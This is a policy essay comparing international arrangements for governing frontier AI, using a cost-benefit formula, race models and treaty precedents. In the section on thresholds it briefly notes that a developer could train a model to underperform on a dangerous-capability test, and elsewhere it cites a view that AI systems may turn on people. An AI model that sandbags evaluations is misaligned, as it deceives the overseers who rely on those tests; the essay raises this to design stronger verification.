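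Smuggling has turned out to be a bigger problem than Belfield assumed in 2024, when he wrote that most assessments considered the diversion of chips small. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. China might therefore take a threat to cut off its supply less seriously, especially as American controls already deny it the best chips. The threat would be stronger if China first gained legal access that it could lose, but Washington would then have to relax its controls before seeing any compliance.

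The penalty is also one-sided. Beijing would be accepting a punishment unlikely to be used against Washington, because American companies design most advanced AI chips and the other countries in the supply chain are American partners that would hesitate to cut off the United States. Suppliers can also weaken the penalty by trading access to chips for other concessions. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* reported that in March 2026 the US administration was drafting a rule that would require buyers of 200,000 chips or more to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, and to admit export control officers. Site visits would help an agreement, but a buyer that can obtain chips by investing has less reason to obtain them by improving its safety rules.

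Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working would make the penalty faster, because it would also affect chips that a country already owned. Foster plans to propose such licences in Congress next year. Ansari considers the political objection to disabling chips remotely more serious than the technical one, since few countries would run hospitals and ministries on machines that a foreign government could switch off. One answer is to require several governments to approve a shutdown, but if the United States and China both had to agree, neither could punish the other. If approval from any two of three countries were enough, the third country would decide every dispute between the United States and China, and both would have to trust it before they signed.

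## Comparing the options with numbers

Governments have to weigh the price of negotiating, inspecting and punishing against the safety they would get, how long they would wait for it, and the chance that the talks fail. One formula can hold all of this:

net value = q × (H − t) × (e × B − r) − C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The benefit per year if every developer did everything that safety requires |
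| e | The share of that benefit the arrangement secures |
| r | Its yearly cost, including compliance |
| H | The number of years in which an arrangement could still make a difference |
| t | The years until it starts to work |
| q | The chance that it comes about at all |
| C | The cost of creating it |

The gain in each year of operation is e × B − r. Multiplying it by H − t gives the gain over all the years the arrangement works, and multiplying by q allows for the chance that the arrangement never exists. Governments pay C even if the talks collapse. If t is greater than H, the arrangement arrives too late and C is lost.

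### Four options worked through

The inputs below are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. They follow the pattern of the earlier evidence, in which stronger arrangements achieve more but take longer and fail more often. B is set at 100 a year, so the other amounts are percentages of a year of full safety.

| Option | q | t | e | r | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
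| Informal body | 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Treaty without inspectors | 0.5 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 10 |
| Agency with inspectors | 0.2 | 6 | 0.70 | 10 | 30 |

The treaty provides benefits of 30 a year and costs 3 a year, for a net benefit of 27 a year. It works for six of the ten years, so it would be worth 162 if it were certain to happen. With a 50% chance of happening, its expected value is 81, or 71 after subtracting the creation cost of 10.

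| Option | Expected gain per working year, q × (e × B − r) | Net value over 10 years | Net value over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 8.6 | 80 | 208 |
| Informal body | 11.7 | 103 | 279 |
| Treaty without inspectors | 13.5 | 71 | 274 |
| Agency with inspectors | 12.0 | 18 | 198 |

The informal body comes first over both periods, but its lead over the treaty at 25 years is so small that raising the treaty's chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent would reverse it.

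With these inputs, a pledge is best if H is less than about 2.7 years, the informal body is best if H is between about 2.7 and 28 years, and the treaty is best if H is longer. The agency is never best, because its expected gain per year is below the treaty's. An agency would secure more than twice as much as a treaty if it existed, but it is much less likely to exist.

The formula gives a benefit in year 25 the same weight as one next year. Discounting benefits by 5 per cent a year lowers all four results. It also widens the informal body's lead over the treaty at 25 years from about 5 to about 20, because the treaty's benefits come later.

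### Changing one input at a time

Because the inputs are guesses, the next table shows which of them matter. It changes one of the agency's inputs at a time and leaves the rest alone. The starting value is 18 over ten years.

| Change to the agency | Net value over 10 years |
|---|---|
| Costs nothing to run or comply with (r = 0) | 26 |
| Secures the full benefit (e = 1) | 42 |
| Costs nothing to create (C = 0) | 48 |
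| Starts work in 3 years instead of 6 | 54 |
| Has a 40 per cent chance instead of 20 | 66 |

Even with no creation cost, the agency would be worth less than half as much as the informal body. Halving the delay helps more than removing the creation cost, and doubling the chance of success helps most. Opening sooner would not be enough for the agency to match the informal body, because even an agency that opened today would yield only 90. The agency would need a chance of success of about 0.56 to match it, nearly three times the assumed figure.

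The treaty is closer, and would match the informal body if its chance rose to 0.70 or if it took effect in 1.6 years. If it took effect in 25 months, as the Montreal Protocol did, it would yield 97.

A dispute about creation costs, such as the one between Jupille and Abbott, therefore matters less to the choice than it might appear to. If one adviser puts the agency's creation cost at 30 and another puts it at 10, their scores for the agency differ by 20 points. If they instead disagree about its chance of success, with one estimating 0.2 and the other 0.5, their scores differ by 72 points.

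Raising B does not change the ranking either. If a government believed the danger to be ten times greater, so that B was 1,000, the informal body would yield about 1,197 over ten years, the treaty 881 and the agency 522. People who are more worried about AI often favour stronger institutions, but in this formula a higher B raises the benefit of every option by the same factor. It can justify an agency that would otherwise have a negative net value, since the agency breaks even only when B reaches about 68. To prefer the agency to the informal body, a government would also need some other belief, for instance that fear will make governments more willing to agree, or that weak measures do not work.

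### When partial restraint buys nothing

So far we have assumed that the benefit is proportional to the restraint achieved, so an arrangement that achieves 30 per cent of the necessary restraint prevents 30 per cent of the harm. That is reasonable for incident reports, because people learn something from each additional report. It is much less reasonable for a limit on training, because a single developer outside the limit could cause the disaster that the limit was meant to prevent.

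The next table supposes that restraint below some minimum gives no safety at all.

| Option | No minimum | Minimum of 20 per cent | Minimum of 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 80 | −10 | −10 |
| Informal body | 103 | −18 | −18 |
| Treaty without inspectors | 71 | 71 | −19 |
| Agency with inspectors | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a minimum of one half, only the agency has a positive value, so doing nothing would be better than any of the other options. The negative figures assume that governments keep paying for a useless arrangement for all ten years, as they sometimes do.

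Economic models give some reason to expect a minimum. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk comes only from the leading firm's capabilities getting ahead of safety research, so an agreement that held back only the second firm would not reduce it. The model also allows the risk to jump as soon as capabilities pass the safety threshold, in which case exceeding it even slightly is dangerous.

Some restraints could even make e negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Extra resources per firm have opposite effects on risk in small and large markets, so a cap on resources could raise the chance of disaster in one of them. In the model, commitment devices and resource regulation improve welfare only in some environments. Negotiators who cannot tell which environment they are in have a reason to prefer terms they can revise.

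The shape of the benefit is therefore a better guide to the choice than the cost of founding an institution. For common test methods, the first column of the table is probably about right, so an informal body is enough. For a limit on the most dangerous training runs, the last column may be more accurate.

### What published estimates can supply

Published analyses estimate parts of this calculation, but they don't compare a pledge, an informal body, a treaty and an agency. Some use no numbers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses qualitatively when such limits should be relaxed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a rule that a country will race if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the advantage of winning, exceeds the shared loss from a catastrophe, but it doesn't assign values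 to those quantities. In a 2026 forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann reported not having seen great analysis of the benefits lost by pausing or slowing AI.

**The chance of success.** AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an account of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's writers give such a deal a 5 to 20 per cent chance. The deal would not create a single world regulator, but its verification makes it the nearest published match for the agency in the table. On these inputs, the agency needs a 12.5 per cent chance of success to break even over ten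 years. It gains 18 at 20 per cent and loses 18 at 5 per cent.

**The share of the benefit.** Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if the deal happens. He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the risk without a deal were 50 per cent, the deal would remove 70 per cent of it, which happens to equal the e of 0.70 assumed for the agency. If the risk without a deal were 20 per cent, e would be only 0.25.

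Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If nothing agreed after 2028 could help, H, the number of years that matter, would be about two. The pledge would then yield 12 and the informal body 10, while the treaty and the agency would each yield a loss equal to its creation cost. But in *AI 2040* the deal postpones the dangerous period, so H depends partly on what governments do. The formula holds H fixed, so it undervalues any arrangement that would delay that period.

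**The value of safety.** The US government generally values a statistical life at $10 million when it sets health and safety rules, according to a Stanford GSB (2026) article on the economist Charles Jones's work. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. If the risk arises within the next two decades, 5 per cent a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, including AI disasters.

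One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. An inspectorate on the scale of the IAEA would cost hundreds of millions, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for the US–China deal would cost single-digit billions. Verification would therefore cost little compared with the spending that Jones's method would justify. The losses that could matter at this scale are secrets, freedom of action and the AI systems that companies do not build.

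Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a private investor's model, estimates how share prices would respond if an international agency drastically limited AI development for two years from 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls by 27.8 per cent, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down by 17.6 per cent a year later. The immediate fall ranges from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent under different assumptions about how central AI is to growth and how much its value depends on new training runs. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5 per cent for one year and 29.6 per cent for four, probably because the model assumes that regulation would continue to slow progress after the pause ended.

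If 340 million Americans would each pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death, removing it is worth $34 trillion. On this rough estimate, a pause that cost $20 trillion would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 of a percentage point to be worth it.

That figure is only a rough guide. Part of the fall in share prices reflects expected profits that customers would otherwise have paid to shareholders, and Bayesian Investor assumes that without a pause markets would come to expect economic growth of 30 per cent a year by 2040. On the other side of the comparison, the $10 million figure was meant for small risks to individuals, and Americans could not pay $34 trillion in one year because it is more than they produce. Even so, the comparison shows why two careful people can disagree about a pause when their estimates of how much risk it removes differ by only a percentage point or so.

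### The benefits that restraint postpones

A large objection to the whole calculation is that B counts the harm restraint prevents but not the lives that could be lost by delaying AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out this tradeoff only for people alive today.

He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33 per cent.

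The choice is about when to launch superintelligence, since waiting can make a launch safer. If people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year and the starting risk is 20 per cent, waiting a year is worth it only if safety work cuts that risk to about 18 per cent. For most of Bostrom's parameter settings the best delay is zero or a few years, though very high risk combined with slow safety progress justifies a longer wait. Discounting the future reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring, so it lengthens the best delay unless life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now.

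Much of this argument depends on adding up life-years. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 per cent of people today so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would accept that. The argument also leaves out future generations, which are the main reason many people fear extinction more than other disasters. But Bostrom's objection still has force against any arrangement that stops development. In the formula, the postponed benefits belong in r. They would be slight for an agreement on incident reports or a month of testing, but for a long pause they could be the largest drawback. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which is another way e could fall below zero.

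### Options that work together

The formula also compares the four options as if a government could choose only one. Suppose a government sets up the informal body while seeking the treaty, and closes the body if the treaty takes effect. The body works alone from year 1 to year 4, which is worth 35. The remaining six years are worth 162 with the treaty and 70 without it, or 116 on average if the treaty has an even chance of taking effect. Adding 35 and 116 and subtracting both creation costs gives 139, compared with 103 for setting up only the body.

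| Combination | Net value over 10 years |
|---|---|
| Informal body only | 103 |
| Informal body, then the agency if it succeeds | 112 |
| Informal body, then the treaty if it succeeds | 139 |

When the stronger options are treated as additions, they need a much lower chance of success to justify an attempt. The treaty has to add more than its creation cost of 10 to what the body would have achieved anyway, which it does on average if its chance is above 11 per cent. The agency needs a chance of about 16 per cent, so it is worth trying at the assumed 20 per cent, although it looked like a poor choice when ranked alone.

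That result holds only if pursuing one option does not change the chances of the others. If experience in the informal body raised the treaty's chance from 50 to 60 per cent, the combination would yield 148. If the body satisfied public demand for action so well that the treaty's chance fell to 5 per cent, the combination would yield 98, and the treaty talks would no longer be worth holding.

Technical work could help as much as diplomacy. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety research widens the range of conditions in which firms will hold back together and narrows the range in which they will race. So a body that only shared safety research could make it easier to agree on a limit later. But in their model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

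### Who gains and who pays

A positive total doesn't help if the country whose consent matters most would lose. The formula accounts for this with a lower q, and two models give some idea of the size of the effect.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the model assumes a 15 per cent chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. The paper examines how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning, for pausing to be the better choice when the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

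If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. It wins safely in about 70 per cent of cases and causes a catastrophe in about 12 per cent. With K as the cost of a catastrophe, the pause holds if

0.5 ≥ 0.695 − 0.123 × K,

so K must be at least about 1.6. A state would keep pausing while its rival raced only if K were at least 8.9. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to.

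If one state is ahead and has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will keep the pause if K is at least 0.4, but the follower will do so only if K is at least 2.8. The follower must therefore think a catastrophe about seven times as bad as the leader needs to before the same agreement suits it. Using a single value for B hides this difference. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision and each state as one actor, although a president facing an election may value the next two years far more than the country as a whole should.

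In other circumstances, the leader may be the reluctant one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of defecting first, which is the value of winning a race multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance that the first defector wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is the same, that limit falls to 56 per cent.

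The same calculation applies to joining. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement expects a payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and would refuse terms worth 1. The other side could persuade it to join with concessions worth a little more than 0.08, such as a larger share of the permitted computing power. This model probably overstates how willing states are to cooperate, because it gives losing to a rival the same value as extinction.

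### Pricing a catastrophe

An expected value also treats a one-in-five chance of strong protection as equal to a certainty of weak protection. Under the informal body, 85 per cent of the original danger remains. A government that could not survive that danger might reasonably pay more for the agency than its average result suggests, just as households buy insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout. B is also a yearly amount, whereas an irreversible catastrophe happens once and ends the benefits of every later year.

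Ministers who cannot put a price on such an event can instead solve the formula for the value of B at which the agency breaks even. Over ten years, it breaks even if a year of full safety is worth about 68, or nearly seven times the agency's yearly cost. If its real yearly cost, counting secrets, lost sales and delayed products, were $50 billion, and the other inputs kept the same proportions, full safety would have to be worth about $340 billion a year. Jones's 1 per cent of GDP is close to that for the United States alone.

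## When to act and in what order

A government can set up an informal body now and still pursue a treaty later, so it has to decide when to act as well as which arrangements to choose. Some advocates want agreements in place before AI causes a disaster. Others think serious talks are pointless until the main powers want the same thing. A third group would draft the texts now and expects governments to sign them after a shock.

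### Building before a crisis

António Guterres makes the most prominent case for acting early. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In July he had told governments "do not wait". Gokmen (2026), in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*, reports his argument that delay in agreeing common rules will leave governments and the public with less influence over how AI turns out.

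Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that Guterres wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot apply the rules alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. His list contains no limit on training, where the temptation to cheat is strongest, so an agreed text within a year is at least conceivable.

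Guterres's request is still only an appeal. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to take part. On the same day, Guterres also made a more modest version of the request, asking members to "begin discussions" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He leaves office at the end of December. Others at the UN's AI meetings in July expected little binding law soon. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), a deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, calls binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

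### Waiting until interests align

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks work of this kind mostly aims at the wrong moment. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan kept building battleships at ruinous expense, despite good arguments against the race. Agreement became possible when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. The conference then settled the relative size of the fleets in only twelve weeks.

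Leicht sees no such alignment of interests on AI. The United States can regulate its companies through domestic law and wants little from other governments on AI. Verification would expose secrets that the United States and China both guard closely, and the countries that most want rules have little to bargain with.

He also expects governments to change their minds during the talks. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from officials and reopened their compromises, and the act almost failed. Treaty negotiators could settle their differences over deepfakes and copyright and find two years later that their leaders cared mainly about jobs or military power.

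Both examples support waiting less than they seem to. Waiting for a naval treaty wasted money, but warships were easy to count and took years to build, so a late agreement could still undo much of the damage. Governments may not be able to do the same with AI. The treaty also left smaller warships unrestricted, and the competition moved to cruisers. The reopened text of the AI Act became law, and it is the reason the EU could ratify the Council of Europe's convention with so little new legislation.

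Leicht expects several small openings for international agreement and wants governments to prepare for them. These could follow an attempt to make a pathogen with AI, the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state, or a race that starts to hurt the countries winning it. Leaders would then meet at short notice and reach a narrow agreement. His best precedent is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Russian and Chinese support, though the United States left it three years later. He also warns that leaders at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts and made a disastrous peace, so he wants short, modular proposals written before a crisis meeting.

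### Preparing now and signing after a shock

Leicht's view is close to that of Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House. They regard waiting for a crisis as second best, but doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules without one. They compare three crises to find out what makes a crisis productive.

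| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, the G20, a forum of financial regulators | Stricter bank capital rules and a stronger international board |
| WannaCry, a computer attack that hit over 200,000 machines in a day, 2017 | A new British cyber security centre, but no international body with authority | Better crisis management in Britain, little change internationally |
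| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization, without enforcement powers | Separate national responses and a pandemic treaty with weak duties |

Their main finding is that crisis responses worked best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already existed. The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a good example. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, and governments adopted a binding convention on the subject that September, which entered into force in October.

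Three cases are too few to prove the point, and COVID-19 shows that an existing institution is not enough on its own. Wilkinson and colleagues think the financial response also benefited from harm that hit every major economy at once, causes that experts understood, and officials with the authority to act fast. During the pandemic, governments argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

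An AI disaster could easily follow the second pattern. If a Chinese model helped someone attack American hospitals, or an American company's agent shut down a Chinese port, the two governments would first argue about who was to blame. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing joint investigations as well as treaty drafts. They propose giving the national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis, setting up private channels between governments, and rehearsing with simulated emergencies.

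The drafts would set out the scope, main obligations and methods of enforcement in advance, and include optional parts that could be adapted to the emergency. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone regime to another group of gases, began as an American-led draft that was ready years before enough governments would accept it.

Preparation also includes agreeing on what a meeting is for. When American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Scott Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, thinks 2026 is a much better time to start.

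### What the disagreement turns on

Guterres, Leicht and Wilkinson's team could all support writing drafts today. They disagree about whether early institutions make later action easier or use up political will, and about whether a usable warning will come.

The evidence for and against building institutions early concerns different kinds of work. In Leicht's example of wasted effort, officials agreed on who would give up what, and their leaders then reopened the deal. The successes that Chatham House describes depended on trained staff, monitoring systems and people who knew whom to call, all of which keep most of their value when politics changes. A government could therefore accept Leicht's argument against negotiating detailed limits now and still fund testers, inspectors and a secretariat.

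A usable warning has to be serious enough to change leaders' minds, clear enough that they agree on the cause, and early enough to leave them time to act. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in mid-2026 that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late, Stokel-Walker reports. Leicht thinks a wake-up call becomes less likely as officials grow used to rapid progress.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business said that development needed to slow down. President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Within weeks, the warning had led him to sign a one-page voluntary accord with the companies, a kind of agreement the White House already knew how to make.

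A rough calculation shows how the two disagreements interact. Suppose governments have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on a strong limit today. After a usable warning, their chance is 30 per cent if nobody has prepared and 60 per cent if drafts and trained staff are ready. If they try today and fail, their chance after a warning is 60 per cent if the failed talks left useful drafts and 30 per cent if the talks left everyone tired and suspicious.

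| Chance of a usable warning | Wait without preparing | Prepare, then sign after the warning | Try now, and failure leaves useful drafts | Try now, and failure uses up goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% | 21% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 37% | 24% |
| 80% | 24% | 48% | 53% | 32% |

If failed talks do no harm, trying now is always better than only preparing. If they use up goodwill, trying now is better only when the chance of a usable warning is below about 30 per cent. Someone who expects the first serious AI accident to be unrecoverable should therefore push for a treaty immediately, even at the risk of spoiling later talks. These invented numbers leave out any damage done during the wait, and counting it would strengthen the case for an early attempt.

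### Spreading the cost over time

Governments can also divide an agreement into steps, paying for the cheap ones now and the expensive ones when they know more.

| Sequence | First step | Later step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty, then protocol | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.5 years |
| Informal body, then stronger mandate | Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | Financial Stability Board, 2009 | 10 years |
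| Duties above a threshold | Scoring rules for large banks, 2011 | Extra capital for high scorers, from 2016 | About 4 years |
| Fixed term with review | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Decision on extension, 1995 | 25 years |

Alongside the Vienna Convention, governments passed a resolution to continue talks on the gases that damage the ozone layer and to hold a conference on a protocol, if possible in 1987. Setting that date probably mattered more than the convention's legal force, since diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol a year before the convention took effect. They needed the first step to produce a shared account of the science and a date for the next meeting.

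Governments can also sign a framework and then stop there. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries and did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Meanwhile, governments could point to the convention as evidence that they were acting. The Council of Europe's AI convention carries the same risk, because it allows for further agreements but sets no date for one. A framework for frontier AI could set a year for its first protocol and require ministers to explain publicly if they miss that deadline.

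The G7 countries founded the Financial Stability Forum after the Asian financial crisis so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could compare risks. It had a small secretariat in Basel and no treaty. Less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, G20 leaders turned the forum into the Financial Stability Board. They admitted large emerging economies, including China, and gave it a broader mandate. Members also agreed to review each other's rules regularly.

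The network of AI safety institutes could grow in a similar way. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that it should host teams of experts who can respond across borders in an emergency, and China could join when governments strengthen it, as it did in finance. But the Forum was weak for ten years and did not prevent the crisis that led governments to strengthen it. Countries outside it had little influence over the rules that followed. Countries that want to influence AI rules after a crisis therefore have a reason to join the weak bodies now.

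### Duties that start at a threshold

An agreement can be binding from the first day even if most of its duties do not yet apply. For example, regulators score the world's largest banks on factors such as size, complexity and links to other banks. Only banks above a certain score must hold extra capital, which starts at 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets and rises in steps to 3.5 per cent.

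Some AI rules already work this way. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives the example of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework tightens scrutiny as a model's capabilities pass set levels. The conditional AI safety treaty would use the same approach to win over sceptical governments.

When a threshold for action is set in advance, disputes move to whether it has been met. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus outbreak was an international emergency, and the organisation declared one a week later. Its rules at the time allowed only an emergency or no emergency, but in 2024 governments added a higher level for pandemics.

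Raising requirements in several small steps makes each dispute less important. When a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets moves up one of the lower steps, it must typically find another $5 billion of capital, which is costly but not enough to make wrecking the system worthwhile. A single threshold between free release and a complete pause would make a model's whole value depend on one test result, so its developer would contest every detail.

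Companies can also game thresholds. Regulators have measured certain bank activities at the end of the year, and banks have cut back on those activities at that time. In 2024 regulators proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI developer could stop a training run just short of a compute limit, or train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test. The agreement therefore has to name the tester, allow unannounced tests, and state whether the stricter duty applies during a dispute about a threshold.

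### Agreements that expire

A government may refuse a permanent treaty because it cannot tell who will gain from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Barbara Koremenos, 2001) models parties that learn how an agreement divides the benefits only from experience with it, so they can limit its length and renegotiate with better information. A limited term becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the division grows. But renegotiation takes resources, and it helps only if the parties can distinguish the agreement's effects from those of other events, which Koremenos calls noise.

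A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let a renegotiation cost k, and let outdated terms cost v more per year with each year that passes. Over a term of T years, the average yearly cost is k/T for bargaining plus vT/2 for outdated terms. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k / v).

If k is 10 and v is 0.05, the best term is 20 years. If circumstances change a hundred times as fast, so that v is 5, the best term is two years. It falls only to a tenth because bargaining more often than that would cost more than it saved. Cutting the cost of renegotiation to a quarter, for instance with a standing secretariat, would halve the term to one year.

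Koremenos's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but countries such as Italy and West Germany hesitated to give up nuclear weapons for good before they knew what the bargain would mean for their security and civilian nuclear industries. The compromise was a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the parties made it permanent. A later study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found support for the same reasoning in a random sample of agreements. Fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and less common where they had greater drawbacks.

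Frontier AI changes quickly, which is a reason to keep agreements short, but noisy data would make a very short agreement hard to evaluate. If serious incidents fell in the first year, governments could not easily tell whether the agreement, better engineering or luck was responsible. A review every two or three years with good incident data would probably be more useful than a new negotiation every six months.

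*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger loses something by accepting terms that make an agreement hard to leave. A fixed term can help, as it did in the coffee agreement of 1962. Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that protected their existing share, while African producers expected to grow quickly, and the limited term let both sides accept quotas for the time being. If the United States and China each expect to lead in AI, both will prefer a short agreement, so they would at least agree on its length.

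A fixed-term agreement can expire, or its parties can make it permanent and lose the pressure that comes with renewal. New START allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026, after Russia had already suspended its participation. The permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meant that countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. An AI agreement could avoid both outcomes by renewing automatically for short terms unless a set number of parties objected.

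### Delay and rival bodies

Other institutions are taking shape while governments wait. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that the UN's forum on AI is advancing while China aims to build an alternative structure, most clearly through the Shanghai organisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expects several overlapping bodies in any case, and warns that dissatisfied states can choose whichever body suits them or found rivals that undermine the originals.

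Rival bodies can merge, but slowly. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two parallel groups on how states should behave in cyberspace, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. The first finished its work in 2021 and the second in 2025, and a single permanent forum has now replaced them.

Technical standards may become hard to change sooner than diplomatic bodies do, because companies build products and regulators write rules around them. The International Telecommunication Union adopted a standard for benchmarking AI models in March 2025, and Stokel-Walker describes a state-backed Chinese academy leading the effort to turn it into a testing system. If American and European regulators adopt different tests in the meantime, a common method will become harder to introduce each year. Even governments that intend to wait on everything else therefore have good reason to agree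 on test methods early, while few people have to change what they do.
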